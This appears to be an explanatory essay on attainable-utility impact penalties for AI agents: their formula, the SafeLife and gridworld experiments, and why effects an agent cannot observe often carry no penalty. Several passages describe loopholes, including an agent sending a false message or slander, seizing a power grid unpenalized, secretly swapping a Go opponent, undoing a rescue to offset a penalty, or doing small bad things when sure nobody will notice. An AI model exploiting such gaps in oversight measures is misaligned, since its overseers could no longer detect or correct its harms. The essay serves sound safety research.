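# Influence an AI agent cannot observe, and whether impact penalties can register it

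## How an attainable-utility penalty is built from an agent's observations

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the need for one with a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize that. Suppose, though Turner does not specify this, that the robot's only sensor is a camera pointing straight ahead and that the card lay at its feet. The owner searches for the card all evening and then phones the bank. The robot receives the same images it would have received if it had not kicked the card, so a penalty computed from those images cannot register the kick.

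Turner's own proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures an action's impact by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which the designers may pick at random. An agent that stays able to serve many goals probably stays able to serve the one its designers should have given it. Part of the appeal is that designers don't have to list the things the agent should leave alone, such as vases and credit cards. But for an agent that learns through sensors, they have to calculate its ability to pursue those goals mostly from sensor data. A capable agent could affect people in many ways that never appear in this data, such as by changing what they believe or whom they trust.

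### States, observations and action values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which, together with the agent's action, determines the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the value of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A reward 100 steps away keeps about two thirds of its value when γ is 0.996, but less than 5% when γ is 0.97.

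For a given reward function, the *optimal action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The *attainable utility* of a state is its highest action value, the most the agent could expect to collect if it pursued that reward function.

An *observation* is what the agent's sensors or inputs deliver at one time step. When the observation contains the whole state, as with a chessboard in plain view, the environment is *fully observable*. Otherwise it is *partially observable*, and whatever the current observation leaves out is *hidden state*, such as an opponent's cards, the credit card under the fridge, or what the owner is thinking. The agent can't check hidden state directly, but it can remember earlier observations or keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in.

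Papers on attainable-utility penalties mostly write Q(s, a), where s is the state. This notation is harmless in a fully observable environment, but in a partially observable one it obscures the fact that a trained network receives only observations and uses them in place of the state.

### The formula

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replace the agent's original reward with this one:

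R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward, which the designers assume is incomplete. The sum runs over n auxiliary rewards, which serve only to measure impact. For each, Qᵢ is the optimal action value, or in practice a trained network's estimate of it. ∅ is the no-op, the action of doing nothing, so each term between the bars is the difference between what the agent could attain after acting and what it could attain after waiting one step. Dividing by n turns the sum into an average, and λ sets how much that average counts against the task reward. In the 2020 experiments, the agent grew more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher settings.

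The absolute value bars penalize gains in ability as much as losses. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) defends this choice with the example of a factory robot that expects its operators to shut it down. Hiding would let the robot attain far more than it could when switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

Suppose γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every camera frame with a vase in it. If the robot waits, it can keep looking at the vase forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it smashes the vase, it collects 1 for the current frame and nothing afterwards, so the two values differ by 9 and the penalty is 0.9. If it only nudges the vase out of frame and can nudge it back on the next step, it loses one frame, worth 0.9 after discounting, and the penalty is 0.09. Turner and colleagues prove more generally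 that attainable utility can't change by much when the agent can quickly get back to where it was. If the robot kicks the credit card, the frames look the same and both values are 10, so the penalty is zero as long as nothing that follows from the loss changes what the camera can later show.

The formula doesn't include what anyone else can attain. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), the post that introduced the method, considers measuring the utilities that humanity can attain, calls that complicated, and uses the agent's own as a proxy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training agents to care for a weaker party, also notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. The proxy is reasonable for a broken conveyor belt, which neither the robot nor its owners can use afterwards, but much less obviously so for a lost credit card,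 which only the owner had any use for.

### Three versions of the auxiliary goals

What an auxiliary goal takes as its input has changed over the method's history, and the difference decides what the penalty could possibly measure.

In the 2018 post, an auxiliary goal is a utility function over *histories*. It takes the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations and returns a number between 0 and 1. The idealized penalty adds up the changes in attainable utility for every computable function of this kind, giving simpler functions more weight. The agent works out what it could attain using a model that predicts the next observation from the history and the next action. The definition doesn't include a world state, so a vase counts only through the observations that depend on it. Nobody could compute this penalty in full, and for the small gridworld trials in the same post, Turner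 used simpler functions that each check for one particular board state, with a planner that had access to the simulator.

The 2019 paper defines auxiliary rewards over *states*. Its environments are five small gridworlds in which the agent might, for example, wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing human or disable its own off-switch. By default, Turner and colleagues drew 30 random reward functions, each of which assigned every state a number between 0 and 1. The agent read the state directly, and the setup explicitly withheld only the count of time steps. The penalty was therefore based on a complete description of the gridworld, and a random reward function over such descriptions will almost surely assign different numbers to two states that differ in a single crate. As few as five random functions were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. The model-free version failed the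 off-switch test even though the switch was visible to the agent, because it compared each action with the no-op only one step ahead.

Assigning a random number to every state is impractical when there are billions of states, so the 2020 paper uses an *encoder*, a trained network that compresses an observation into a few features. The main experiment used one feature, and its value was the auxiliary reward. The feature was whatever single number best helped a second network redraw the game screen, so nobody chose what it would represent.

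Information about the world may fail to reach the 2020 agent's penalty for several reasons. The sensors may miss it, the encoder may discard it, and the network that estimates action values may fail to learn how it relates to the feature. The 2019 gridworlds had only the last of these problems.

### The SafeLife experiment

The 2020 paper tested the encoder version in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). Cells on a grid are alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies unless it has two or three. An agent moves around the grid, adding or removing cells. It earns reward in "append" tasks for making live cells in marked squares, and in "prune" tasks for removing red cells. The grid also contains patterns of green cells that carry no reward and break easily, and most agents disrupt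 them.

Turner and colleagues gave their agent a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on its position. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect game screens, which the researchers shrank, converted to brightness values and used to train the encoder. Over the next million steps, they trained a network to estimate action values for the encoder's output. They then froze that network and trained the agent on the penalized reward for 3.9 million steps while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. The discount factor was 0.97.

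The researchers compared five training conditions. Two used the task reward alone, one with PPO and one with DQN, both standard learning algorithms. The other three used PPO with a penalty: AUP with the encoder, AUP with a random projection of the shrunken screen in place of the encoder, and a "naive" penalty that grew with the number of cells that differed from their starting values. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from the arrangement they would have reached had the agent never acted, and did not use this score in training. A score of zero is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

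| Task | Board | AUP's side effects, relative to unpenalized PPO | AUP's task reward, against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | static | 27.8% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | static | about 75% | about equal |
| append-still | static, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These were good results for 2020, when side-effect penalties had worked only in toy environments, but they are less impressive when compared with the naive penalty, which simply counts changed cells. On prune-still-easy and append-still, the naive penalty left fewer side effects than AUP did, at some cost in reward. The case for AUP rests on append-spawn, where cells change by themselves and the naive agent usually earned no reward.

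The experiment in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) was also small, with four sets of eight levels per task, and the researchers evaluated agents on the same levels used for training. Some of the findings remain unexplained. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one, whereas more had been better in the 2019 gridworlds. One NeurIPS reviewer called the work a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation. Another doubted that realistic settings would offer a clear no-op or make long random exploration practical.

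### Unrewarded effects and unobserved effects

SafeLife tests whether an agent can learn to leave things alone without being told which things. For this reason, Wainwright and Eckersley call it essential that the green patterns be neutral to the agent's reward. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark page repeats the rule for later entrants, whose penalties must apply to every type of cell and must not single out the green ones. Damage to the green cells is therefore *unrewarded*, meaning that the task reward assigns no number to it. An *unobserved* effect is one that leaves no trace in the agent's sensor data. The kicked credit card is both unrewarded and unobserved, while damage to the green cells was only unrewarded, since the agent could see them on the screen.

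The papers use "unobserved" for scores hidden from the agent, which can obscure the fact that the agent observes the objects being scored. Turner and colleagues call the change in green cells an "unobserved" side-effect metric, and the 2019 gridworlds impose an "unobserved" performance penalty of −2 when the agent pushes the crate into the corner.

For practical purposes, the agent saw the whole board. Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark levels measure 26 by 26 cells, and their edges wrap around, so an agent walking off the right side reappears on the left. A 25 by 25 window on such a board misses one row and one column, or 51 of the 676 cells. These are the cells furthest from the agent, and because the window moves with it, a step toward the missing row or column brings it into view. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses its own generated levels and describes the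 world only as a large finite grid, but Turner's slides in a web summary of the paper describe a level as one square game screen, which fits the benchmark size. The screens fed to the encoder were 350 pixels on a side, which is exactly 14 pixels per cell for 25 cells and does not divide evenly by 26, so they probably showed the same window.

Neither SafeLife 1.0 nor the 2019 gridworlds contain anything with beliefs that the agent could change. SafeLife 1.0 has only single-agent tasks, and the "human" in the gridworlds is a block that moves back and forth or waits for a pallet.

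The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a penalty computed from the screen can protect things on the screen that the task reward ignores. It provides almost no evidence about effects that never reach the screen. The paper acknowledges that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable domains, and that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary action values don't reflect.

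In SafeLife, penalizing changes in the attainable value of a single number spared a good share of the green patterns, even though one number can't describe hundreds of cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable utilities are heavily correlated across reward functions, so an action that ruins many possible goals will usually change the attainable value of whichever one the designers measure. If that holds generally, a penalty could register harms that its auxiliary goals don't describe, which gives some reason for optimism. But all the correlated goals in SafeLife concerned the same visible grid, so the experiment couldn't test whether the correlation extends to goals about things the agent can't observe.

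### Work since 2020

Turner's 2022 thesis collects the AUP papers and recasts the problem as a game between a human and an AI. The human communicates the AI's objective only later, so until then the AI does best by staying ready for a range of plausible objectives. A public code repository, *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, applies the 2020 method to Procgen, OpenAI's set of procedurally generated video games. Turner has also become warier of the framework's language. In a note now at the top of the web summary, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, because reward mostly works as a signal that shapes the network during training. The formula can still be used to compute a penalty, but this criticism weakens the case for describing an agent as "pursuing" an auxiliary reward.

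More recent work tends to keep the comparison with doing nothing but change what is compared. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each imagined action with inaction at the same step, as AUP does, but is designed to penalize only effects that make things worse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do not use action values. Their penalty adds up the differences between the scores a panel of overseers gives to a proposed action and to a cautious default. The overseers may be smaller language models. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, weaker overseers used this penalty to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent. This kind of penalty can respond to anything the overseers have been told about, so it is limited by their information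 rather than by the agent's sensors.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models hidden state explicitly, using a version of the penalty in a partially observable game about whether an AI leaves its off-switch usable. The auxiliary utilities are averages over the agent's belief about the state, and the penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, just ahead of the task itself. The paper proves a theorem about this game, and the proof does not depend on which auxiliary utilities are chosen.

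## When a hidden effect changes the penalty and when it cannot

An effect that the agent can't observe may still change its penalty. Suppose the owner of the lost credit card also charges the robot, and spends all of the next day dealing with the bank. The robot's battery runs flat and its camera shuts off. The robot never sees the card, but it loses a day of camera frames because it kicked the card, and an auxiliary reward for frames with a vase in them would register the loss. If somebody else charges the robot, the penalty stays at zero.

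So a hidden effect changes the penalty only by changing what the agent could later bring about in its own observations. The definition of attainable utility makes this condition exact, which also settles much of an argument researchers had about the method in 2018 and 2019.

### The zero-penalty result

Suppose an agent's auxiliary rewards depend only on features of its observations. The policy it follows after its next action, together with the world, determines the probability of every possible sequence of future features. Suppose also that, for every policy the agent could follow, these probabilities are the same after the action as after the no-op.

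For every auxiliary reward, each policy then earns the same expected total in both cases, because the total depends only on the features. The attainable utility is the highest of these totals, so it is also the same in both cases, and the penalty is zero.

This holds for any number of auxiliary rewards, any formula that turns features into reward, and any λ. It also holds however large the effect is, and whether or not the agent knows about it. An agent with a good model of people might correctly predict that its email will end someone's career. If that career does not affect the agent's future features, sending the email carries no penalty.

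The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The penalty is also zero if the agent can still produce the same set of feature sequences, even if it needs different actions to do so. Suppose an action swaps the functions of two light switches and the agent knows it. Pressing the left switch now has a different effect, but the agent can press the right one instead, so the set of sequences it can produce is unchanged.

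A closely related condition predates impact penalties. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) restates a 2009 definition by Castro and colleagues. Two states are *trajectory equivalent* if they give the same immediate rewards and if any fixed sequence of actions, started from either state, gives the same probabilities for what follows.

For a penalty on features, checking fixed sequences of actions isn't enough, because policies can react to what the agent observes. Suppose one of two switches turns on a light, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the agent gets a single press. Any fixed choice works half the time, even if the agent's action leads a colleague to hold up a sign naming the right switch. But a policy that reads the sign always succeeds. A penalty whose only feature is the light would register this improvement even if the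 encoder discards the sign, provided the value network receives the whole image. This was more or less the case in SafeLife, since Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary networks on shrunken game screens.

### Linear rewards and the set of attainable totals

The auxiliary rewards in the 2020 experiments were *linear* in the encoder's features, meaning that each reward was a sum of the features multiplied by fixed weights. For linear rewards, the condition has a geometric form.

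Pick a policy. For each feature, add up its expected values over time, discounting later ones as usual. This gives a list of totals, one per feature, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are features. Let M_a be the set of all such points that the agent can reach with some policy after action a. The attainable utility of a reward with weights w is then

U_a(w) = max of w · m, over all points m in M_a

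(or the least upper bound, if no policy reaches the maximum). This is the *support function* of the set. It measures how far the set extends in the direction w, as if someone pressed a flat board against it from that side. The penalty for this reward is proportional to the distance the board moves when M_a replaces the corresponding set for the no-op.

The support function measures how far a set extends in each direction, so dents in the set don't affect it. A set's *closed convex hull* is the set with its dents filled in and its boundary included. By a standard theorem, two bounded sets have the same support function exactly when they have the same closed convex hull. So some linear reward registers an effect if and only if the effect changes the closed convex hull of the attainable totals.

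A guarantee that some linear reward will register a change in the hull is much weaker than designers would like, because a fixed reward tests only one direction. If the hull changes, randomly drawn weights have some chance of registering it, as long as the draw can produce every direction. But the chance may be tiny, and the 2020 draw could not produce every direction, because Turner and colleagues drew every weight from between 0 and 1 when the encoder had several features. No auxiliary reward drawn this way would register an effect that changes only how low the agent can keep the features, however many rewards the designers added.

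The 2019 gridworlds also used random rewards between 0 and 1, but there the restriction was mostly harmless. Each state was its own feature, so exactly one feature equalled 1 at any time. Adding the same constant to every weight therefore raised attainable utility by the same amount after the action and after the no-op. Any mix of positive and negative weights was thus equivalent, apart from scale, to a set of all-positive weights, at least until the episode ended.

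In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove something similar about agents in general. If an agent's memory holds enough information to estimate values for a family of "probe" goals, one can approximately reconstruct from that memory how the environment responds to each action. The reconstruction covers only the distinctions that the probe goals test, so it is coarse if there are too few goals.

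### A door light and a false message

Suppose an agent has one feature, which is 1 when a light above a door is on and 0 when it is off. The discount factor is 0.9, so a light that stays on forever is worth 10. A colleague the agent cannot see controls the light. The agent can make one request about the light, and the colleague's answer is final. Before making the request, the agent has one chance to send the colleague a false message.

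We count from the first frame that a request could change, to keep the numbers round. The penalty formula starts two frames earlier, which would multiply every difference below by 0.81.

First, suppose the message is slander about a coworker. The light is off, and the colleague turns it on half the time when asked, with or without the slander. The agent can attain any total from 0 (by never asking) to 5 (by asking). The message changes none of this, so the penalty is zero.

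Now suppose the message claims that the manager wants the agent's requests granted. The colleague believes it and will always turn on the light when asked. The best attainable total rises from 5 to 10, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 5. The agent still can't observe the colleague's belief, but the belief now helps it get the light on.

Finally, suppose the light is already on and stays on unless the colleague turns it off, and the message raises the chance that the colleague turns it off on request from 0.5 to 1. The best total is 10 with or without the message, so a reward for light doesn't register the message. The worst total falls from 5 to 0, which only a reward for darkness (−1 for each lit frame) registers.

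| What the message changes | Attainable totals after waiting | Attainable totals after the message | Penalty with light rewarded | Penalty with darkness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's opinion of a coworker | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of turning the light on when asked | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance of turning the light off when asked | 5 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 5 |

Any reward that depends on a single on-off feature is a constant plus some multiple of that feature, so the two rewards in the table cover every possibility. When rewards can depend on hundreds of features, no list this short covers them all.

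These penalties don't measure how harmful each message is. The slander could easily be the worst of the three, and a true message that got the colleague to cooperate would receive the same penalty of 5 as the lie.

The size of the penalty also depends heavily on the stipulation that the agent has only one chance to send the message. If it could send the same message a step later, waiting would only delay the light by one frame. The attainable total after waiting would be 9 instead of 5, and the penalty would shrink to 1. This weakness made the model-free agent of 2019 fail the off-switch test, and it applies to both visible and hidden effects.

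### Four places where an effect can be lost

The time horizon can keep an effect out of the penalty, just as the sensor, the encoder and the value network can.

The sensor is the hardest of these barriers to overcome. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models under partial observability, proves that an agent can never tell some hidden states apart. If two states produce the same observations and are equally likely to follow from any earlier state and action, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly will always consider them equally probable.

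An agent's own messages usually break the requirement of equal likelihood, because a colleague is more likely to be misled if the agent sends a false message than if it waits. The agent can therefore be nearly certain that it has misled someone without observing any sign of it. Its belief about the colleague changes while its attainable features stay the same, so some researchers prefer to define auxiliary goals over the state the agent infers.

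If a light never came on while the SafeLife agent was exploring at random to collect the encoder's training data, nothing in that training would have led the encoder to represent it. Turner and colleagues also tested an encoder that summarized levels with a single number, increasing the number of levels from 8 to 16, then 32, and finally using a new level for every episode. The agent's task reward fell as the number of levels grew. They suspected that one number couldn't encode so many levels properly, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier and the penalty less meaningful.

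Using a larger encoder to fix this gave mixed results in tests with 4, 16 and 64 features. When every episode used a new level, 16 features showed some promise of reducing side effects without hurting task reward. But in most settings, more features went with more side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder for the value networks to learn. With a larger encoder, the information that a smaller one discards may instead be lost in the value estimates.

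Discounting can make a late difference too small to influence the agent, though it never shrinks the difference to zero. With a fixed planning horizon, anything that happens after the horizon is not counted at all.

Finally, the value network introduces error. If each of its estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the difference between two of them can be wrong by up to 2ε, so effects smaller than that are hard to tell from noise. A harmless action can also receive a penalty because the network misjudged it. More training can reduce these errors, but training on the same inputs cannot recover an effect that never reaches the sensor.

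### Value networks without memory

In the earlier example, the agent can send a message that makes the colleague certain to turn on the light. Suppose the agent's value network has no memory, so its only inputs are the current observation and the action under consideration. When the agent is deciding whether to send the message, sending it is one of the actions the network evaluates. The network can therefore learn that sending leads to a total of 10 and waiting to a total of 5, which gives the correct penalty of 5.

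One step later, the message is no longer an input to the network. The door looks the same whether or not the agent has misled the colleague, so the network must give the same estimate in both cases. If both cases were equally common in its training, the estimate will settle around 7.5.

The agent has already received the penalty for the message itself, and under this formula it shouldn't receive it again. But the penalty can be wrong for later actions whose impact depends on whether the message was sent. Suppose the agent is about to cut the phone line to the colleague and so lose any chance of getting the light on. This destroys a value of 10 if the agent has sent the message and 5 if it hasn't, but the penalty based on the network's estimate is 7.5 either way. Changing the estimate to reduce the error in one case would increase it in the other. Yamin and colleagues define memory as sufficient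 when values read from it are accurate to within some margin. If memory is sufficient, two histories with the same memory contents can't differ in true value by more than twice that margin. Here they differ by 5, so the estimate must be off by at least 2.5 in at least one case.

Whether the network registers the message even at the moment of sending depends on how it learns. A common method, TD(0), moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the network's discounted estimate for the next observation. Here, the next observation is the same after sending as after waiting, so the two estimates converge to the same number and the message carries no penalty. TD(1) learns from the total reward the agent went on to collect. If the agent often asks for the light after sending the message, those totals reflect that asking works better after the message.

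*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) uses the gap between such methods to detect hidden state. The paper proves that the gap is zero in every Markov decision process and almost always non-zero in a broad class of partially observable ones. Training an agent to shrink the gap helped it learn what to remember. Designers could use the same check on auxiliary value networks. It should flag the colleague who controls the light, but it couldn't flag the slander, because no future reward or observation depends on the slander.

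Turner and colleagues used a one-step rule like TD(0) in 2019, and their 2020 networks used a setting of 0.95 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. The choice hardly mattered for hidden effects in either case because the agents could see almost everything, but it would matter in an office, where an agent would see less.

An agent can be good at its auxiliary goals without remembering everything needed to calculate the penalty. Yamin and colleagues prove that competence sometimes requires memory. If two hidden conditions lead to the same observed state, and each requires an action there that is clearly worse in the other, then any agent that performs nearly optimally in both must arrive with different memories. But this applies only when the best action differs between the conditions. In the door example, the best way to get the light on is to ask, whether or not the colleague believes the message.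 An agent could pursue that goal perfectly without remembering what it sent, and still miscalculate the penalty for cutting the phone line.

### The debate over observation-based goals

Turner deliberately defined the 2018 auxiliary goals over observations. The main alternative, *relative reachability*, was developed by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and colleagues, and penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach states of the world. It requires designers to choose an *ontology*, a scheme of the things and properties in the world, and to decide which differences between states matter. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argued that his method avoids this. For advanced agents, he expected that designers could "just drop in a few observation-based utility functions." He reasoned that forms of power such as money, computing resources and freedom from shutdown help with almost any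 goal, so almost any goal should register their gain or loss.

This argument is right, and fairly impressive, for the message that wins the colleague's cooperation. A goal about a door light registers a change in somebody's mind, even though no designer had to define "belief" or "colleague". But the argument holds only when the hidden effect changes the agent's own prospects, and the slander doesn't change them.

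A gain in power also registers only for goals that the agent couldn't already achieve in full. One of Turner's suggestions was to use a single auxiliary goal that is worth 1 as long as nobody has switched the agent off, which he described as a direct measure of power. An agent that is already certain to stay on has the highest possible attainable utility for this goal. Taking control of a power grid couldn't increase that utility, so the agent could do it without any penalty.

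Turner had a partial answer to cases like the slander. People who disapprove of what an agent has done may switch it off, and an agent that is off can attain nothing. Almost any action with hidden consequences slightly changes the chance of shutdown, so *Towards a New Impact Measure* predicts that agents would avoid actions their overseers might dislike. A hidden effect can therefore influence the agent's observations, but the resulting penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. Turner noted that the agent would still do small bad things if it were practically sure that nobody would find out.

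The 2018 post also proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal (the "no free attainable utility" theorem). The slander changes neither, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that the theorem also assumes the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, and that even an infinite set can fail if it leaves some out.

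Shah imagined a world in which broken vases and flowerpots stay broken. The auxiliary goals give different weights to intact vases and intact flowerpots, and value nothing else. If everything is already broken at the start, the set of attainable totals is a single point at zero whatever the agent does, so no action carries a penalty. Turner accepted this but expected many finite sets of goals to work in practice, as long as they weren't always zero. A less contrived example is a penalty based on a thousand different goals about office lighting, which would not register a change in a coworker's reputation unless that change affected the lights.

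In 2019, Krakovna argued that random goals over a detailed description of the world would mostly concern things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive the molecules avoids this problem, but it may also fail to perceive things people do care about, such as a poisonous gas in the room. If designers improve the agent's perception so that it can detect the gas, it may also pick up some of the irrelevant detail.

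Turner replied that critics kept misreading his method as a claim about the state of the world. He said that a calculator's output depends on the physical state of the solar system, but the calculation isn't *about* the solar system. Shah then clarified that the penalty does depend on the state, since an agent that moved to a state where it had taken over the world would receive a large penalty. Turner's point was that one can describe the method's overall effect, which is to discourage power grabs and irreversible changes, without mentioning states.

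Krakovna responded by describing a hierarchy in which physical microstates determine observations, a representation groups those observations, and features summarize the groups. If the representation puts every observation in a single group, the penalty is always zero. So the penalty depends on how designers represent the world. At best, it is the same for every representation that distinguishes between situations people value differently.

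The zero-penalty result mostly supports Krakovna. If the gas harms people in ways that never affect what the agent can attain, the penalty is zero, even though the method isn't "about" states. But attainable utility covers the whole future, not just the single moment her hierarchy describes. If the gas sickens the technicians who keep the agent running, the agent's features may change a week later, and the release then adds a discounted amount to the penalty even though no sensor ever detected the gas.

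Turner offered another case as evidence for his side, in which an agent paints part of a wall yellow and its auxiliary goals are random weightings of the pixels it sees. Even for a goal that assigns low value to yellow, the attainable value hardly changes, because the agent can look at another part of the room. That is correct, but the convex-hull condition covers every direction, and the attainable value for a goal that assigns *high* value to yellow would rise if there had been nothing so yellow to look at before. Unfortunately, the ability to look away also reduces the penalty for visible damage in the same way, whether the damage is a bit of paint or an injured person on the floor.

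A commenter on the 2018 post proposed a case of deliberate concealment. An agent playing Go online against a friend secretly redirects the game so that the moves come from GNU Go, a simple program, while the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat its friend, but a goal defined over later screens doesn't register the change. Turner answered that the goal should give credit only after a check of who the opponent is. The commenter replied that the agent had made the on-screen name unreliable, so checking it wouldn't help. Stuart Armstrong built a more general version of this problem, in which the agent controls its own future observations.

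The penalty in the Go example would actually be zero only if the program played exactly as the friend would have. If the program plays worse, winning becomes easier, and the penalty registers that change. So a hidden effect can produce a penalty for a reason that has little to do with why people would object to the effect.

Turner later moved some way towards his critics. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) still argues that people judge impact by what they can attain, not by how much the world has changed. But it adds that the ontology has to let you represent what you care about and can't be ridiculous, as in "everything is a single state". For an auxiliary goal, this roughly requires its features to reflect what people value, which brings back some of the choice that observation-based goals were supposed to avoid.

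In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner recommended giving auxiliary goals the same format as the agent's main reward, which would probably be defined over objects more than molecules. He also defended using the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's, arguing that if people can still correct the agent and the agent can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much people can lose. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent's value estimates reflect what people value, which isn't always true. For example, they don't reflect the value of a coworker's reputation when the agent's only feature is a door light. Asked about corrigibility, meaning an agent's openness to correction, Turner said he didn't think the method really helps against manipulation, except to the extent that manipulation is a means to power and the method stops the agent from gaining power.

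## Effects outside the agent's view and effects that come later

An effect missing from the agent's current observation may still appear in a later one, either because the agent moves or because the effect takes time to arrive. Attainable utility covers the agent's whole future, so in principle it accounts for both cases. In practice, penalties based on it miss many of these effects, and the standard fix for late effects causes new problems.

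### Whether the agent has a reason to look

Suppose a robot's auxiliary reward is 1 for every camera frame with a vase in it. The discount factor is 0.99, so a vase that stays in view forever is worth 100. The only vase is in another room, and the robot could get it on camera in 20 steps, which makes the attainable utility about 82. The robot then drags a cable that it knows will pull the vase off its table. The attainable utility drops to 0, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 82, even though nothing on camera changed when the vase broke.

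If a second vase is put in front of the robot, it can attain 100 by staying where it is, whether or not the other vase is broken, so the penalty is zero. The robot could still walk next door and film the pieces, but its auxiliary goal gives it no reason to. With an auxiliary goal that rewards frames of broken pottery, the penalty would register the damage, but designers who added that goal would presumably have already anticipated the damage.

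In SafeLife, the agent could bring any missing cell into view with one step, so the experiment hardly tested effects the agent cannot observe. In a 2021 note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post about the gridworld and SafeLife results, Turner expected the method to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for AI that is below human level, serves one person, and physically handles nearby objects. He thought that effects across the world might never show up in the auxiliary values. His restriction excludes an agent that works by sending emails, since nearly all of its effects are at a distance.

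### How discounting shrinks late effects

The discount factor determines how much a late change can count. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used a discount factor of 0.99 in its gridworld tests, between the values in the two main AUP papers.

| Discount factor | Where researchers used it | Weight of a change 20 steps away | Weight of a change 500 steps away |
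|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | SafeLife, 2020 | 54% | 0.00002% |
| 0.99 | Krakovna and colleagues | 82% | 0.7% |
| 0.996 | AUP gridworlds, 2019 | 92% | 13% |

Suppose the robot loosens a shelf in front of it, so that the only vase will unavoidably fall 500 steps later. The robot loses every frame that would have shown the vase from then on, but at a discount factor of 0.99 those frames are worth only 0.66 in total, less than a single such frame now.

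When an effect is both out of view and late, its weight in the penalty depends on the longer of two delays, the time until the effect happens and the time the agent would need to reach a place where it could observe it. If the shelf is in a room 20 steps away, the penalty is still 0.66, because the robot could get there well before the fall. The penalty is 0.24 if the room is 600 steps away.

If a step lasts one second, 500 steps is about eight minutes, so damage that appears next week has practically no weight. Designers can raise the discount factor, but in Turner and colleagues' crate test, performance peaked at about 0.996 and fell as the factor moved closer to 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. Krakovna and colleagues left out the undiscounted version of attainable utility because they had trouble getting it to converge.

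### Three baselines

An impact penalty compares the current state with a *baseline*, which represents how things would otherwise be. The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the state of the world when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, an attainable-utility penalty led the agent to push the sushi off the belt, because the human would otherwise have eaten it and the agent would have been penalized for the lost options.

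The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The human eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the belt carries a vase towards an edge where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction world, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*, which means undoing the results of one's earlier actions.

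The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The AUP formula uses this baseline by comparing each action with the no-op. Once the vase is off the belt, an intact vase is the default, so putting it back would be a new impact. With this baseline, attainable-utility penalties passed both belt tests. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in their own gridworlds. The agent blocked a pallet on its way to a human with the starting-state baseline, and put a rescued vase back with the inaction baseline.

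### Simulating what follows an action

The stepwise baseline has a serious weakness: it can leave late effects unpenalized. Suppose the robot puts the only vase on a conveyor belt and could take it off again on the next step. Its attainable utility is 100 whether it has just put the vase on the belt or waited, so the penalty is zero. The robot then does nothing, which never carries a penalty, and the vase falls off and breaks.

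An *inaction rollout* closes this loophole by simulating what happens if the agent acts and then stops. The designers compare the action followed by k no-ops with k + 1 no-ops. In the first simulation the vase breaks and the attainable utility is 0, while in the second the attainable utility remains 100. Putting the vase on the belt therefore carries a penalty of 100.
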